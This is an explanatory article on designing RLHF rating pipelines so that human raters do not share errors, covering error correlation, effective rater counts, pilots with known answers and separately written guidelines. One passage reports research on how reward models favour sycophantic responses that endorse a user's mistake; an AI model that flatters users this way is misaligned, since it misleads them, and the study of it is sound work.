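# Designing rating pipelines so that raters do not share errors, and what it costs

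## Why several raters can make the same mistake

Developers of chatbots and other language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) need to know which of two answers to a question is better, but for many requests no automatic test exists. For example, a computer can't check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone as reliably as it can check a sum. So developers pay people to compare answers, then use the comparisons to rank models and to train them through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

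Raters, the people who do the comparing, make mistakes, so projects usually have several raters judge each item and combine their choices. This works when raters make mistakes for different reasons, but fails when they all make the same mistake for the same reason. That can easily happen, because the raters on a project often read the same instructions, work for the same firm and use the same interface.

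### From two answers to a reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how a developer first signs a contract with a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages raters. The two then agree on a guideline, the written instructions and examples that teach raters how to judge. A small contract costs about $500,000, and a typical one delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks. The first weeks go on calibration, and the developer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones.

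*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail about the next steps than most developers have given. It describes 40,476 items that the chip maker NVIDIA released for anyone to use. Each item is a prompt, sometimes with the earlier turns of a conversation, and two answers from different models. Three to five raters judge each item independently. Each rater picks a point on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero for a tie, and writes a sentence or two to justify the choice.

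The pipeline then has to combine several judgments into one label, most simply by majority vote, or by averaging if raters give scores. Wang and colleagues keep the three ratings closest to each other, discard the item if those three span more than two points, and otherwise round their average to a whole number.

Developers also check whether the raters agree. An agreement score measures how often raters give the same label, usually corrected for the agreement that guessing would produce. The common choice for two raters is Cohen's kappa, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. If two raters agree on 82% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and allows missing labels. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89, using a version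 that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They credit strict recruitment and quality control, and a filter that removes outlying ratings and contested items. Suppose five raters give +2, +2, +1, −2 and −2. The filter keeps the first three ratings and labels the item +2. If the two dissenters had looked up a claim in the second answer and found it false, the filter would discard their finding and raise the agreement score.

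The developer uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs according to human preferences. Training raises the score of the answer that raters preferred and lowers the score of the other, until the gap between the two scores predicts how often raters would choose one answer over the other. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores.

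### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose a guideline gives six examples of a good answer, and in all six the good answer is the longer one. The guideline never says that longer is better, but raters who study the examples may all learn to prefer longer answers. This habit usually does little harm, since longer answers are often more complete. But sometimes the longer answer is padded or contains a false claim, and then the whole team picks it. This is a shared error, meaning that several raters make the same mistake on the same item for a common reason. Raters also misread dates, click the wrong button and lose concentration late in the day. Those are random errors, because one rater's mistake has nothing to do with another's.

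In an invented example, every rater is wrong on 18% of items. If the errors are all random, a majority of five raters is wrong on about 4.4% of items and a majority of eleven on 0.7%. Suppose instead that half of the 18% comes from the length habit. Raters then err 10% of the time on nine items in ten, and 90% of the time on the tenth, where the longer answer is worse. Five raters now get 10.7% of items wrong, and eleven get 10.0% wrong. Voting removes nearly all the errors on the other nine items but makes the result on the tenth worse, because a single rater has a one in ten chance of rejecting the padded answer and a majority of five has less than one in a hundred. Averaging has the same weakness, since errors in opposite directions cancel but a bias that all the raters share stays in the average at full size.

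*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups solve problems reliably, proves that majority voting has an error floor that no number of voters can remove exactly when some shared circumstance can make the voters more likely to be wrong than right. If shared influences only add noise, and each voter stays right more than half the time, the vote still converges on the truth, but more slowly, as though the group had fewer members. Statisticians express this loss as an effective number of raters.

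*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared mistakes limit the accuracy of a majority vote, though it tested AI models rather than human raters. Fifteen models answered multiple-choice legal questions with known answers. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

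Preference items seldom come with an answer key, so developers rely on agreement scores, which cannot distinguish correct labels from shared bias. In the invented example, two raters agree on 82% of the items where the length habit misleads them and on 82% of the items where it does not, and kappa is 0.64 for both groups. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels that people and AI models produce together, therefore treats a correct label and a shared bias as two possible explanations for agreement and updates the odds between them as new judgments come in.

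Statistical models of rating error can also fail to separate a bad guideline from difficult items. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits a rater's error into a part due to the item (it is ambiguous), a part due to the rater (she lacks medical knowledge, say) and a momentary slip. If all the raters learned from one guideline, the mistakes it causes will look like item difficulty, since everyone gets the same items wrong. Only raters who learned from something else could show that the items were easy and the guideline was bad.

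Carelessness is not always random, either. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority judgment on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

### Where shared errors come from

The most obvious source of shared mistakes is the guideline that all the raters read. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets for which crowdworkers had written test questions after reading instructions with examples. On average, about 73% of a dataset's instruction examples followed one dominant wording pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions that workers then wrote. For two of the datasets, they also looked at questions from workers who had seen no examples,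 and the pattern was much rarer in those questions. These workers were writing, not rating, so the study supports the length example only by analogy. A guideline can also bias raters explicitly. For programming items, Wang and colleagues asked raters to consider whether the code had enough comments, and a developer whose users want code without comments would have gotten the same wrong preference from every rater.

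Raters who share an employer can also come to share habits through its recruitment, training and feedback. In HelpSteer3, the vendor Scale AI supplied the raters for English-language and programming items, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for multilingual items. Scale AI's raters tended to call one answer clearly better, while Translated's raters hedged. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI's training, explicit or not, encouraged strong verdicts, but they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier. Nobody can separate the two explanations, because the vendors rated different items. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that working conditions matter too. Raters cluster by vendor, region and schedule, so strain or repeated exposure to distressing material could shift a whole cluster's preferences together.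 The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis.

Many projects also show raters a model draft (a label, score or explanation from an AI model) before they decide. A mistake in the draft then reaches every rater who reads it. Using drafts from two models may help less than expected if both models give the same wrong answers, as models did on questions about Colombian law.

Raters may also see each other's decisions or know which answer the project lead expects, and going along is easier than arguing. Raters whose vendor scores them on agreement with colleagues have another reason to guess what those colleagues will choose.

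Finally, raters may all lack the same knowledge. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two screened experts had each judged. On 2,885 of them, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other. On 9.2% of these, the two groups chose opposite winners. The study has no independent answer key, so it does not establish that the experts were right, and the two experts disagreed with each other on half of the full set.

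Each of the five designs goes after one of these channels.

| Source of shared error | How the mistake spreads | Design that attacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Same guideline | All raters learn the same misleading rule or example | Separate teams with separately written guidelines |
| Same employer and training | One firm's recruitment and coaching shape every rater | Several vendors |
| Same model draft | All raters start from one suggestion | Blind rating, without sight of a draft |
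| Sight of other ratings | Raters go along with the majority or the expected answer | Contrarian raters, whose job is to oppose that answer; blind rating also helps |
| Same lack of expertise | No rater can spot the flaw | Expert audit, in which specialists re-label a sample |

Apart from the expert audit, each design removes only one source of shared error. Two vendors working from one guideline can still make the same mistakes because of it, and two teams with different guidelines may both know nothing about pharmacology. The expert audit leaves the main raters as dependent on each other as before, but estimates or corrects their errors.

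### Why training on the ratings makes it worse

Shared errors can stay hidden when ratings are used only to rank models. Despite their reversals, Jha's two groups put six models in exactly the same order. Jha warns against taking much comfort from this, and estimates that the same differences would displace at least one model in a ten-model ranking with probability 0.86. Training is more vulnerable to these errors in any case, because a reward model learns from individual items.

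Random rating errors do fairly little harm to reward models. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on one benchmark was 0.843 with clean labels, 0.804 with 25% random noise and 0.757 with 50%. A uniform shift in how raters used the scale also had hardly any effect, so it is not a major concern if a team is equally generous to every answer. Problems arise when raters favour a feature that one answer has and the other lacks, such as greater length.

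Such a lean can affect training without changing any majority vote. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of two equally good answers, where a shared lean raises the preference for one from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the favoured answer a reward about 0.12 higher than the other's. In the standard formula for RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the original model. If λ is 0.1, a value chosen here for illustration, the odds more than triple.

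Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested how reward affects behaviour. They took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or wrongly challenges a right one, generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Where agreement had scored higher, choosing from more responses made the selected one more likely to endorse the user's mistake; on the remaining prompts it became less likely. The paper's mathematical analysis traces such a gap to raters who favour agreement, but the experiment examined reward models, not raters.

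Developers can try to correct a known bias after the ratings are in, but the results are mixed. The raw preference for length can be slight. In the human data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Yet Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, list wordiness among the recurring side effects of RLHF. When they penalised length while training a small model, its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, overcorrect and can score a concise wrong answer above a correct one. These problems are a good reason to prevent shared errors while people are still rating.

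### How little developers publish

Nobody outside the big laboratories knows how often their raters make the same mistakes. Lambert calls preference data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Even public datasets often lack the information needed to measure it. Of the four that Jha tried, one had a single rater per conversation and another was released with the individual ratings already merged.

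Much of the evidence on the five designs therefore comes from other fields: software engineering for separate teams, medical screening for blind and expert reading, and psychology for assigned dissent. Those results apply only partly to rating, because errors in those fields are easier to confirm. A biopsy can eventually show whether two radiologists missed the same tumour, and running a program shows whether it crashes, but there may never be a test that shows a rater preferred the wrong condolence letter.

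## Measuring error correlation and what it costs

A developer can measure how often its raters make the same mistakes before it pays for a second vendor or a second guideline. It has several raters label the same items, whose correct labels it already knows, and counts how often each pair of raters is wrong on the same item. The pair's error correlation measures how much more often this happens than their separate error rates would predict. The developer can use the correlation to estimate the team's effective number of raters.

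### A pilot on items with known answers

The developer first collects known-answer items, whose correct labels are established without relying on the raters under test. Specialists normally do this labeling, using the methods of an expert audit. The items should come from the project's own mix of requests, because raters who share mistakes about code may not share them about condolence letters.

Each rater in the pilot then labels every item alone. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann ran this kind of test on people and image-recognition programs in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), and they advise showing each person the items in a different random order. Otherwise everyone gets tired on the same last fifty items, and the mistakes they make from fatigue look like shared errors.

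The developer marks each label right or wrong and, for each pair of raters, counts the items that both got wrong. Suppose two raters are each wrong on 200 of 1,000 items. If their errors had nothing to do with each other, they would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items, or about 40. If the count is 111, something is making them fail together. The error correlation puts the difference on a standard scale:

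r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two raters' error rates, and p₁₂ is the share of items that both got wrong. The result, r, is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two columns of zeros and ones. It is 0 when the raters' errors are unrelated and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same items. In the example, r = (0.111 − 0.04) / 0.16, or about 0.44. For a team of five, the developer averages r over the ten pairs.

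*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives a more intuitive way to interpret error correlation. When two raters are equally accurate, a correlation of 0.44 is what you would see if one copied the other on 44% of items and judged the rest independently. A shared guideline can produce the same correlation without any copying.

Error correlations are harder to compare when raters differ in accuracy. If one rater is wrong on 10% of items and another on 30%, the correlation between their errors cannot exceed about 0.51, even if the weaker rater repeats all of the stronger rater's mistakes. When a task has more than two possible labels, two raters can both be wrong but choose different labels, so the developer should also count how often they choose the same wrong one. On a scale from −3 to +3, the developer can subtract the correct score from each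 rating and correlate the differences, which keeps the direction of each mistake.

### What five raters are worth

If five raters are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 94.2% of the time. But if a misleading rule in their guideline makes all five wrong on the same 10% of items, and they err independently on 11.1% of the rest, the vote is right only about 89.0% of the time. Each rater is still right on 80% of items, yet the vote is slightly less accurate than that of three equally accurate raters with independent errors. Adding raters who follow the same rule cannot push the vote past 90%, because they would be wrong on the same 10% of items.

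Any two members of this team are both wrong on 11.1% of items, the shared 10% plus 1.1% by coincidence. Their error correlation is therefore 0.44, the same as in the pilot above.

If a developer averages the ratings of N people whose errors have correlation r, the average is as precise as one taken from a smaller number of independent people:

effective number of raters = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, who tend to give similar answers. They call the denominator the design effect. For the invented team it is 1 + 4 × 0.444, or 2.78, so the five raters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. As N grows, the effective number of raters approaches a ceiling of 1/r, which here is 2.25.

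| Raters | Vote right, if errors are independent | Vote right, if all are wrong on the same 10% | Effective number of raters in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 1.8 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100% | 90.0% | 2.25 |

A developer who goes from five raters to nine nearly doubles the labelling bill and gains less than one percentage point of accuracy. If the raters' errors were independent, the four extra raters would have removed about two thirds of the remaining errors.

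### When the effective number gives the wrong impression

The formula is exact for averages, but many projects use majority votes, and two teams with the same error correlation can produce votes of very different accuracy. A different team might never err on 64% of items, while the other 36% are misleading and each rater independently gets them wrong 56% of the time. Each rater is again right on 80% of items, and any two are again both wrong on 11.1%, so the correlation is 0.44 and the effective number is 1.8, as before. But a vote of five is right only 78.3% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. Adding raters lowers the vote's accuracy towards 64%, because each rater is slightly more likely than not to get a misleading item wrong.

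For this reason the developer should also check how often the majority vote on the pilot items is right. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this for nine language models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Kohli then simulated nine judges who had the same error patterns but voted independently, and their majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if they had been independent.

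Because the formula uses the average over all pairs, it can also hide two near-duplicate raters in an otherwise varied panel. As a check, Kohli divided the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which doesn't assume that all pairs are equally correlated. The result was 2.16, so the average was a fair summary of that panel.

Unequal difficulty is a bigger problem. Suppose raters who share nothing are wrong on 10% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, and half the items are hard. Two of them will both be wrong on 5% of items, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were uncorrelated. This is a correlation of about 0.06, so the formula caps the effective number of raters at 16. Yet a majority vote of enough such raters would be right almost every time, because each rater is more likely to be right than wrong on every item. None of the five designs would remove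 this correlation, since it comes from the items.

The usual remedy is to compare raters only within groups of similarly difficult items. Kohli grouped items by how much 100 human annotators had disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap between the real and the simulated vote with three groups and 13.5% with ten. But if developers sort items by their own raters' errors, they will also remove part of the shared error they are trying to measure, because mistakes caused by a bad guideline make items look difficult. It is safer to sort items by the errors of people who learned from a different guideline.

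A pilot can also separate lasting mistakes from slips by showing each rater some items twice. Chew and colleagues give the example of a rater who marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth as true the first time and false the second. Extra raters will cancel slips like this. If the rater gives the same wrong answer both times, the developer should look for a cause and check whether other raters gave it too.

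### Correlations that researchers have measured

The closest numbers to an error correlation among RLHF raters come from other kinds of judgment, and each has its own distortion.

Geirhos and colleagues analysed a laboratory experiment in which ten people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and sorted them into 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. The pictures were deliberately confusing, with the texture of one object laid over the shape of another. The average correlation between two people's errors was 0.33, measured as Cohen's kappa on right and wrong answers, which equals r when both people are equally accurate. The participants made snap judgments and had no long guideline to misread, so the correlation probably reflects the confusing pictures and ordinary human eyesight.

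Kohli also estimated how correlated people's errors are, using the 100 human labels that each sentence pair already had. Ten labels drawn at random were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset, which implies a correlation between 0.08 and 0.16. The true correlation is probably higher, because the answer key was the majority label of the same 100 people. Whenever most of them made the same mistake, it became the answer key and was counted as correct.

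Medical screening avoids that circularity, because later tests usually show who had the disease. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed up 106,093 Dutch mammograms for two years. Two radiologists from a group of eight had read each one. The first radiologist caught 63.9% of the cancers, and at least one of the two caught 68.8%, so both missed 31.2%. Assuming the second radiologist was about as good as the first, both would have missed only 13% if their errors were independent, and the actual error correlation is about 0.79.

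That figure is too high, for two reasons. The second radiologist could see the first one's opinion and only tried not to look at it before deciding. Some of the cancers also grew after the screening, so nobody could have seen them on the image. Radiographers, who take the X-rays, also read every mammogram, so the second problem can be partly corrected by counting only the 592 cancers that at least one of the four readers flagged. Of these, the first radiologist missed 17% and both radiologists missed 10%. The correlation falls to about 0.54, again assuming equally good radiologists. It would have been lower still if the second radiologist had been blind to the first one's opinion.

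The most extreme values come from asking one language model the same question repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, each of which judged 250 items ten times under each of three prompts. The models judged whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer, and human labels were treated as correct. Among items with the same correct label, Zhang and Martinez compared the variation across items in the share of "yes" ratings with the variation expected if the ten ratings were independent.

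On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most repetitive model under the standard prompt, the formula predicts that doubling the ratings from ten to twenty would raise the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123. The study measured repeated answers from one model at a time, which is closest to asking one person the same question ten times, so it provides little evidence about how often different people err together.

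| Who judged | Error correlation | Five raters are worth | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sorting confusing pictures (Geirhos and colleagues) | 0.33 | 2.2 | Hard pictures, no guideline |
| Crowd workers comparing sentences (Kohli) | 0.08–0.16 | 3.0–3.8 | The crowd's own majority is the answer key |
| Radiologists reading mammograms (Duijm and colleagues) | 0.54–0.79 | 1.2–1.6 | Second reader not blind, some cancers not yet visible |
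| Different language models (Kohli) | 0.33–0.44 | 1.8–2.2 | Models, not people |
| One language model, repeated (Zhang and Martinez) | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–1.7 | Models, not people, and the same model each time |

We derived the correlations for radiologists and crowd workers, and the values for five raters, from the published results. The human correlations vary too much for a developer to use one of them for its own project, but they suggest that assuming zero correlation is unsafe.

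### Why the ratings alone are not enough

Known answers are expensive, but a well-established family of statistical methods can estimate error rates from the ratings alone. These methods treat the true label as unknown and find the error rates that best fit the pattern of agreement. In their standard form, they assume that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. When Zhang and Martinez applied such a model to their data, it underestimated the total error rate in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark half. Raters whose errors are strongly correlated are usually unanimous, and the method treats unanimity as a sign of accuracy.

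Zhang and Martinez proposed a replacement, the beta-binomial model. It gives each item its own probability of getting a "yes", which varies around the average. One extra number, the error correlation, describes how much it varies. The new model did much better, but it needs at least five ratings per item to estimate the correlation, and it performs poorly when the correlation is high. In simulations with a true total error rate of 25% and a correlation of 0.75, its estimate of the error rate was still about ten percentage points too low with ten ratings per item.

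Other methods try to learn which workers err together. *Exploiting Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks with Latent Worker/Task Correlation Information* (2020) describes one that divides each true label into subtypes and models the correlations between workers within each subtype. Such methods can detect that two workers behave alike, but it is much harder for them to detect that everyone is wrong. Even with access to the correct answers, the stable methods Kohli tried for combining the nine judges' votes closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel.

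### Extending the formula to several teams

Most of the designs in the following sections divide raters into groups that share less with each other than their own members do. The developer then needs two correlations, one between raters in the same team (r_w, for "within") and one between raters in different teams (r_b, for "between"). With T teams of n raters each, the variance of the average error, as a fraction of a single rater's, is:

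relative variance of the mean = r_b + (r_w − r_b)/T + (1 − r_w)/(Tn)

The term r_b represents mistakes that all the teams make, and it stays the same however many people the developer hires. The difference r_w − r_b represents mistakes that one team makes and the others don't, and its contribution shrinks only when there are more teams. The remainder, 1 − r_w, comes from individual raters, and its contribution shrinks with every extra rater. One divided by the total is the effective number of raters. With a single team, the formula reduces to the simpler one above.

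Here is what six raters are worth if r_w is 0.44, as in the invented team, and the developer arranges them in different ways.

| Correlation between teams (r_b) | One team of six | Two teams of three | Three teams of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

All the arrangements use six ratings per item, so any gain comes from the separation. If the teams still share most of their mistakes (the top row), separating them helps very little. In the other rows, more teams always look better, but each one costs money to set up, so the best number depends on the budget.

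The mammography study provides weak evidence that people with different training share fewer mistakes. Adding the second radiologist's verdict to the first's caught 38 more cancers, while adding the verdict of two radiographers caught 87 more. But the comparison is unfair because there were two radiographers, the radiologists had not seen their opinion, and counting every mammogram the radiographers flagged would have sent 1.96% of women for further tests instead of 1.39%.

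### The same items for every team

Estimating r_b requires raters from different teams to label the same items, which statisticians call a crossed design. In a nested design, each team labels its own items, so the developer can calculate the correlation within each team but not between teams. The correlation between teams could be anything from zero to r_w, or even higher. In the table above, the range from zero to r_w means that two teams of three could be equivalent to anywhere from 1.9 to 3.2 independent raters, and the developer can't tell whether separating them achieved anything.

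With nesting, the developer also can't tell which team is better, because one team may have had easier items. This may have happened with HelpSteer3's two vendors. Only the pilot items need to go to everyone. Once the developer knows both correlations, it can split the production work however it likes.

### How many items a pilot needs

Shared errors are rare, so a small pilot measures them poorly. In a pilot of 100 items, two raters from the hypothetical team would both be wrong on about 11, and the estimate of their correlation depends on those few cases. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.23 to 0.66, so the five raters could be equivalent to anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 independent ones. With 400 items the interval is about 0.34 to 0.55, and with 1,000 it is 0.38 to 0.51. Averaging over all ten pairs of raters narrows these intervals by only about a quarter, because every pair labelled the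 same items.

Klein and colleagues found similar widths in their own simulations, about 0.2 at 400 items, and recommend using at least 1,000. They advise choosing items that people get right about 75% of the time, and never more than 90%, because a rater who makes few mistakes leaves few errors to correlate. A small pilot on easy items also tends to underestimate the correlation, making raters look more independent than they are. Adding harder items solves this, but the developer then measures the correlation on a harder mix of items than the one it will pay to have rated.

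The simplest way to get an interval is the bootstrap. The developer draws 1,000 items at random from the 1,000 in the pilot, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. The developer does this several thousand times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Each drawn item must keep all its ratings, or the calculation will lose the link between raters that it is supposed to measure. The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling items. If three of a vendor's 300 raters took part in the pilot, the other 297 may share more or fewer mistakes than those three.

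If two teams of three raters each label the same 1,000 items, with every rater labelling every item, they produce 6,000 labels, which would have added 3% to 5% to the labelling work for HelpSteer3. Establishing the 1,000 correct answers will probably cost more than the ratings. The pilot can detect only large differences. If r_w is 0.44 and r_b is 0.20, 1,000 items should be enough to show the difference, but a gap of 0.04 would be too small to distinguish from noise.

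## Separate teams with separately written guidelines

If a pilot shows that raters often make the same mistakes, the developer can have two people write guidelines independently and train a separate team on each. An author who happens to pick six long answers as examples of good ones will still mislead her own team. But the other author has probably picked different examples, so the teams will disagree about padded answers and the developer will see that something is wrong.

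Parmar and colleagues, who studied how people writing test questions imitate the examples in their instructions, give some reason to expect this. Two of their 14 datasets, HotpotQA and QASC, both called for questions that take several steps of reasoning to answer. The examples in each dataset's instructions had a different dominant wording, and in each dataset about half of the workers' questions followed the wording of their own instructions. Giving workers more examples didn't necessarily help. In five datasets, the dominant pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions, although those instructions had relatively many examples.

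### Setting it up

The developer first writes a statement, no more than a page long, of what raters should judge. It covers whom the answer is for, which faults outweigh others, which labels raters may use and how they should handle ties. For a general chatbot, the developer might tell raters to choose the answer that would help the user more, treat a harmful false claim as worse than any fault of style, and mark a pair as too close to call if they can't choose after checking both answers.

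Two authors then turn the statement into guidelines. Each writes her own rules, finds her own examples and prepares her own training. Neither should see the project's old guideline, because both might copy its habits. If both ask the same language model for a first draft, they are no longer working separately. It also helps if they use different methods. One could write a checklist that makes raters verify facts before they compare style, while the other could build her rules from user complaints.

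Answers to raters' questions can carry one team's habits over to the other. Knight and Leveson faced this problem in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), when they had 27 students write the same program separately. They took questions only by e-mail, and if one exposed a general flaw in the instructions, they sent the reply to everyone. Similarly, a developer can have a coordinator answer questions about the shared statement in writing, to both teams, and pass questions about how to apply a guideline only to its author.

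Both teams label the pilot items, so the developer can measure the correlations within and between teams. In production, each item goes to, say, three raters from each team. The developer takes a majority verdict within each team and compares the two verdicts. Counting all six votes together would lose the benefit of separate teams, because if a bad guideline misled all three raters on one team, a single mistake on the other would produce a four-to-two majority for the wrong answer.

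When the verdicts differ, someone who wrote neither guideline decides, using only the shared statement, and records the reason for the disagreement. One guideline may have misled its team, some raters may have made mistakes, both answers may be acceptable, or the statement may not settle the question. Experience from software testing supports looking at every disagreement. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a project in which testers ran three versions of a program side by side, analysed each discrepancy, and found 31 of 33 faults. In two other studies, testers counted a fault as found only if two programs outvoted a third, and found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the difference in procedure may explain part of the gap, since a majority can outvote the one program that is right.

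### What the two guidelines must share

Suppose a user asks whether she can take two painkillers together. One guideline writer decides that a good answer refers her to a pharmacist, and the other decides that it states the safe doses. Their teams will disagree on hundreds of medical items, even though every rater follows the instructions correctly. Because the developer never decided which kind of answer it wanted, whoever resolves the disagreements will set that policy one item at a time.

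Software engineers have the same worry about specifications. Bishop warns that two specifications may not be equivalent, and says that in practice a project would use a single good one unless someone could prove mathematically that the two matched. Knight and Leveson mention a project whose engineers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language, checked them against each other mathematically, and repaired the faults they found before anybody wrote a program.

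The developer cannot prove that two guidelines in ordinary English are equivalent, but it can compare them before training starts by having both authors label the same 50 items and explain each choice to the coordinator. If they want different things from an answer, the coordinator amends the shared statement. If they want the same thing but one of them has overlooked a false claim, the coordinator leaves the guidelines alone, because the developer uses separate teams to get differences of this kind. Telling these cases apart takes judgment, and a coordinator who corrects too much will make the two guidelines alike.

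Some disagreements will remain because both answers are fine. Bishop gives the example of a railway control system that must let one of two trains pass first. Either choice is safe, so two correct programs may give different answers. Raters need a way to report such cases, or the developer will count them as errors.

### Why separate teams still fail on the same items

Separating the teams does not remove the correlation that comes from some items being harder than others, which the previous section described. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled this for programs that separate teams write from one specification. In terms of rating, let θ be the difficulty of an item, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen team gets it wrong. Two separate teams then both get it wrong with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all items gives:

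P(both wrong) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared mean is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. Since a variance can't be negative, the true rate is never lower than this, and it is higher whenever items differ in difficulty.

Suppose two teams each have a 5% chance of getting an item wrong on the same 80% of items and a 50% chance on the remaining 20%. Each team is then wrong on 14% of items overall. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.14 × 0.14, or 2.0%, of items. The actual figure is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.5², or 5.2%, and nearly all of it comes from the hard items. The correlation between the teams' errors is 0.27.

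Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. An item can then have one difficulty for the first method, θ_A, and another for the second, θ_B:

P(both wrong) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance can be negative. Suppose each method finds 20% of items hard, as before, but no item is hard for both. Each team is still wrong on 14% of items, but both are wrong on only 1.2%, compared with about 2% if their errors were independent. If the hard items overlap as much as expected by chance, the covariance is zero.

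Bishop reports a real case of negative dependence. Two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor had faults in similar functions, but one could fail only by outputting 1 when the correct answer was 0, and the other only by outputting 0 when the correct answer was 1, so they could never fail together. Similarly, if one guideline leads raters to overrate long answers and the other leads them to overrate short ones, these biases can't cause both teams to err on the same item.

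The two models suggest that requiring teams to use different methods helps more than just keeping them apart. Engineers call this requirement forced diversity. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* showed that, in theory, it could also make redundant hardware components fail together less often than if their failures were independent. But some items, such as a question about a rare drug interaction, are hard under any guideline, and they raise the covariance however carefully the developer chooses who writes the guidelines.

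### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best evidence on whether separate teams make different mistakes comes from software engineering, where the approach is called N-version programming. Several teams each write their own version of a program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output.

Knight and Leveson had students at two universities, in Virginia and California, each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile at an incoming object. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier trial revealed ambiguities. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

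Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. One of the Californian programs failed 97 times, and on 94 of those tests a program from Virginia failed too. Fewer than one such coincidence would be expected by chance.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student left out the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blamed this on a weak grasp of geometry, not on the specification, and noted that the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Rewriting the instructions would not have reliably prevented such mistakes, because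 the students already had the misunderstanding.

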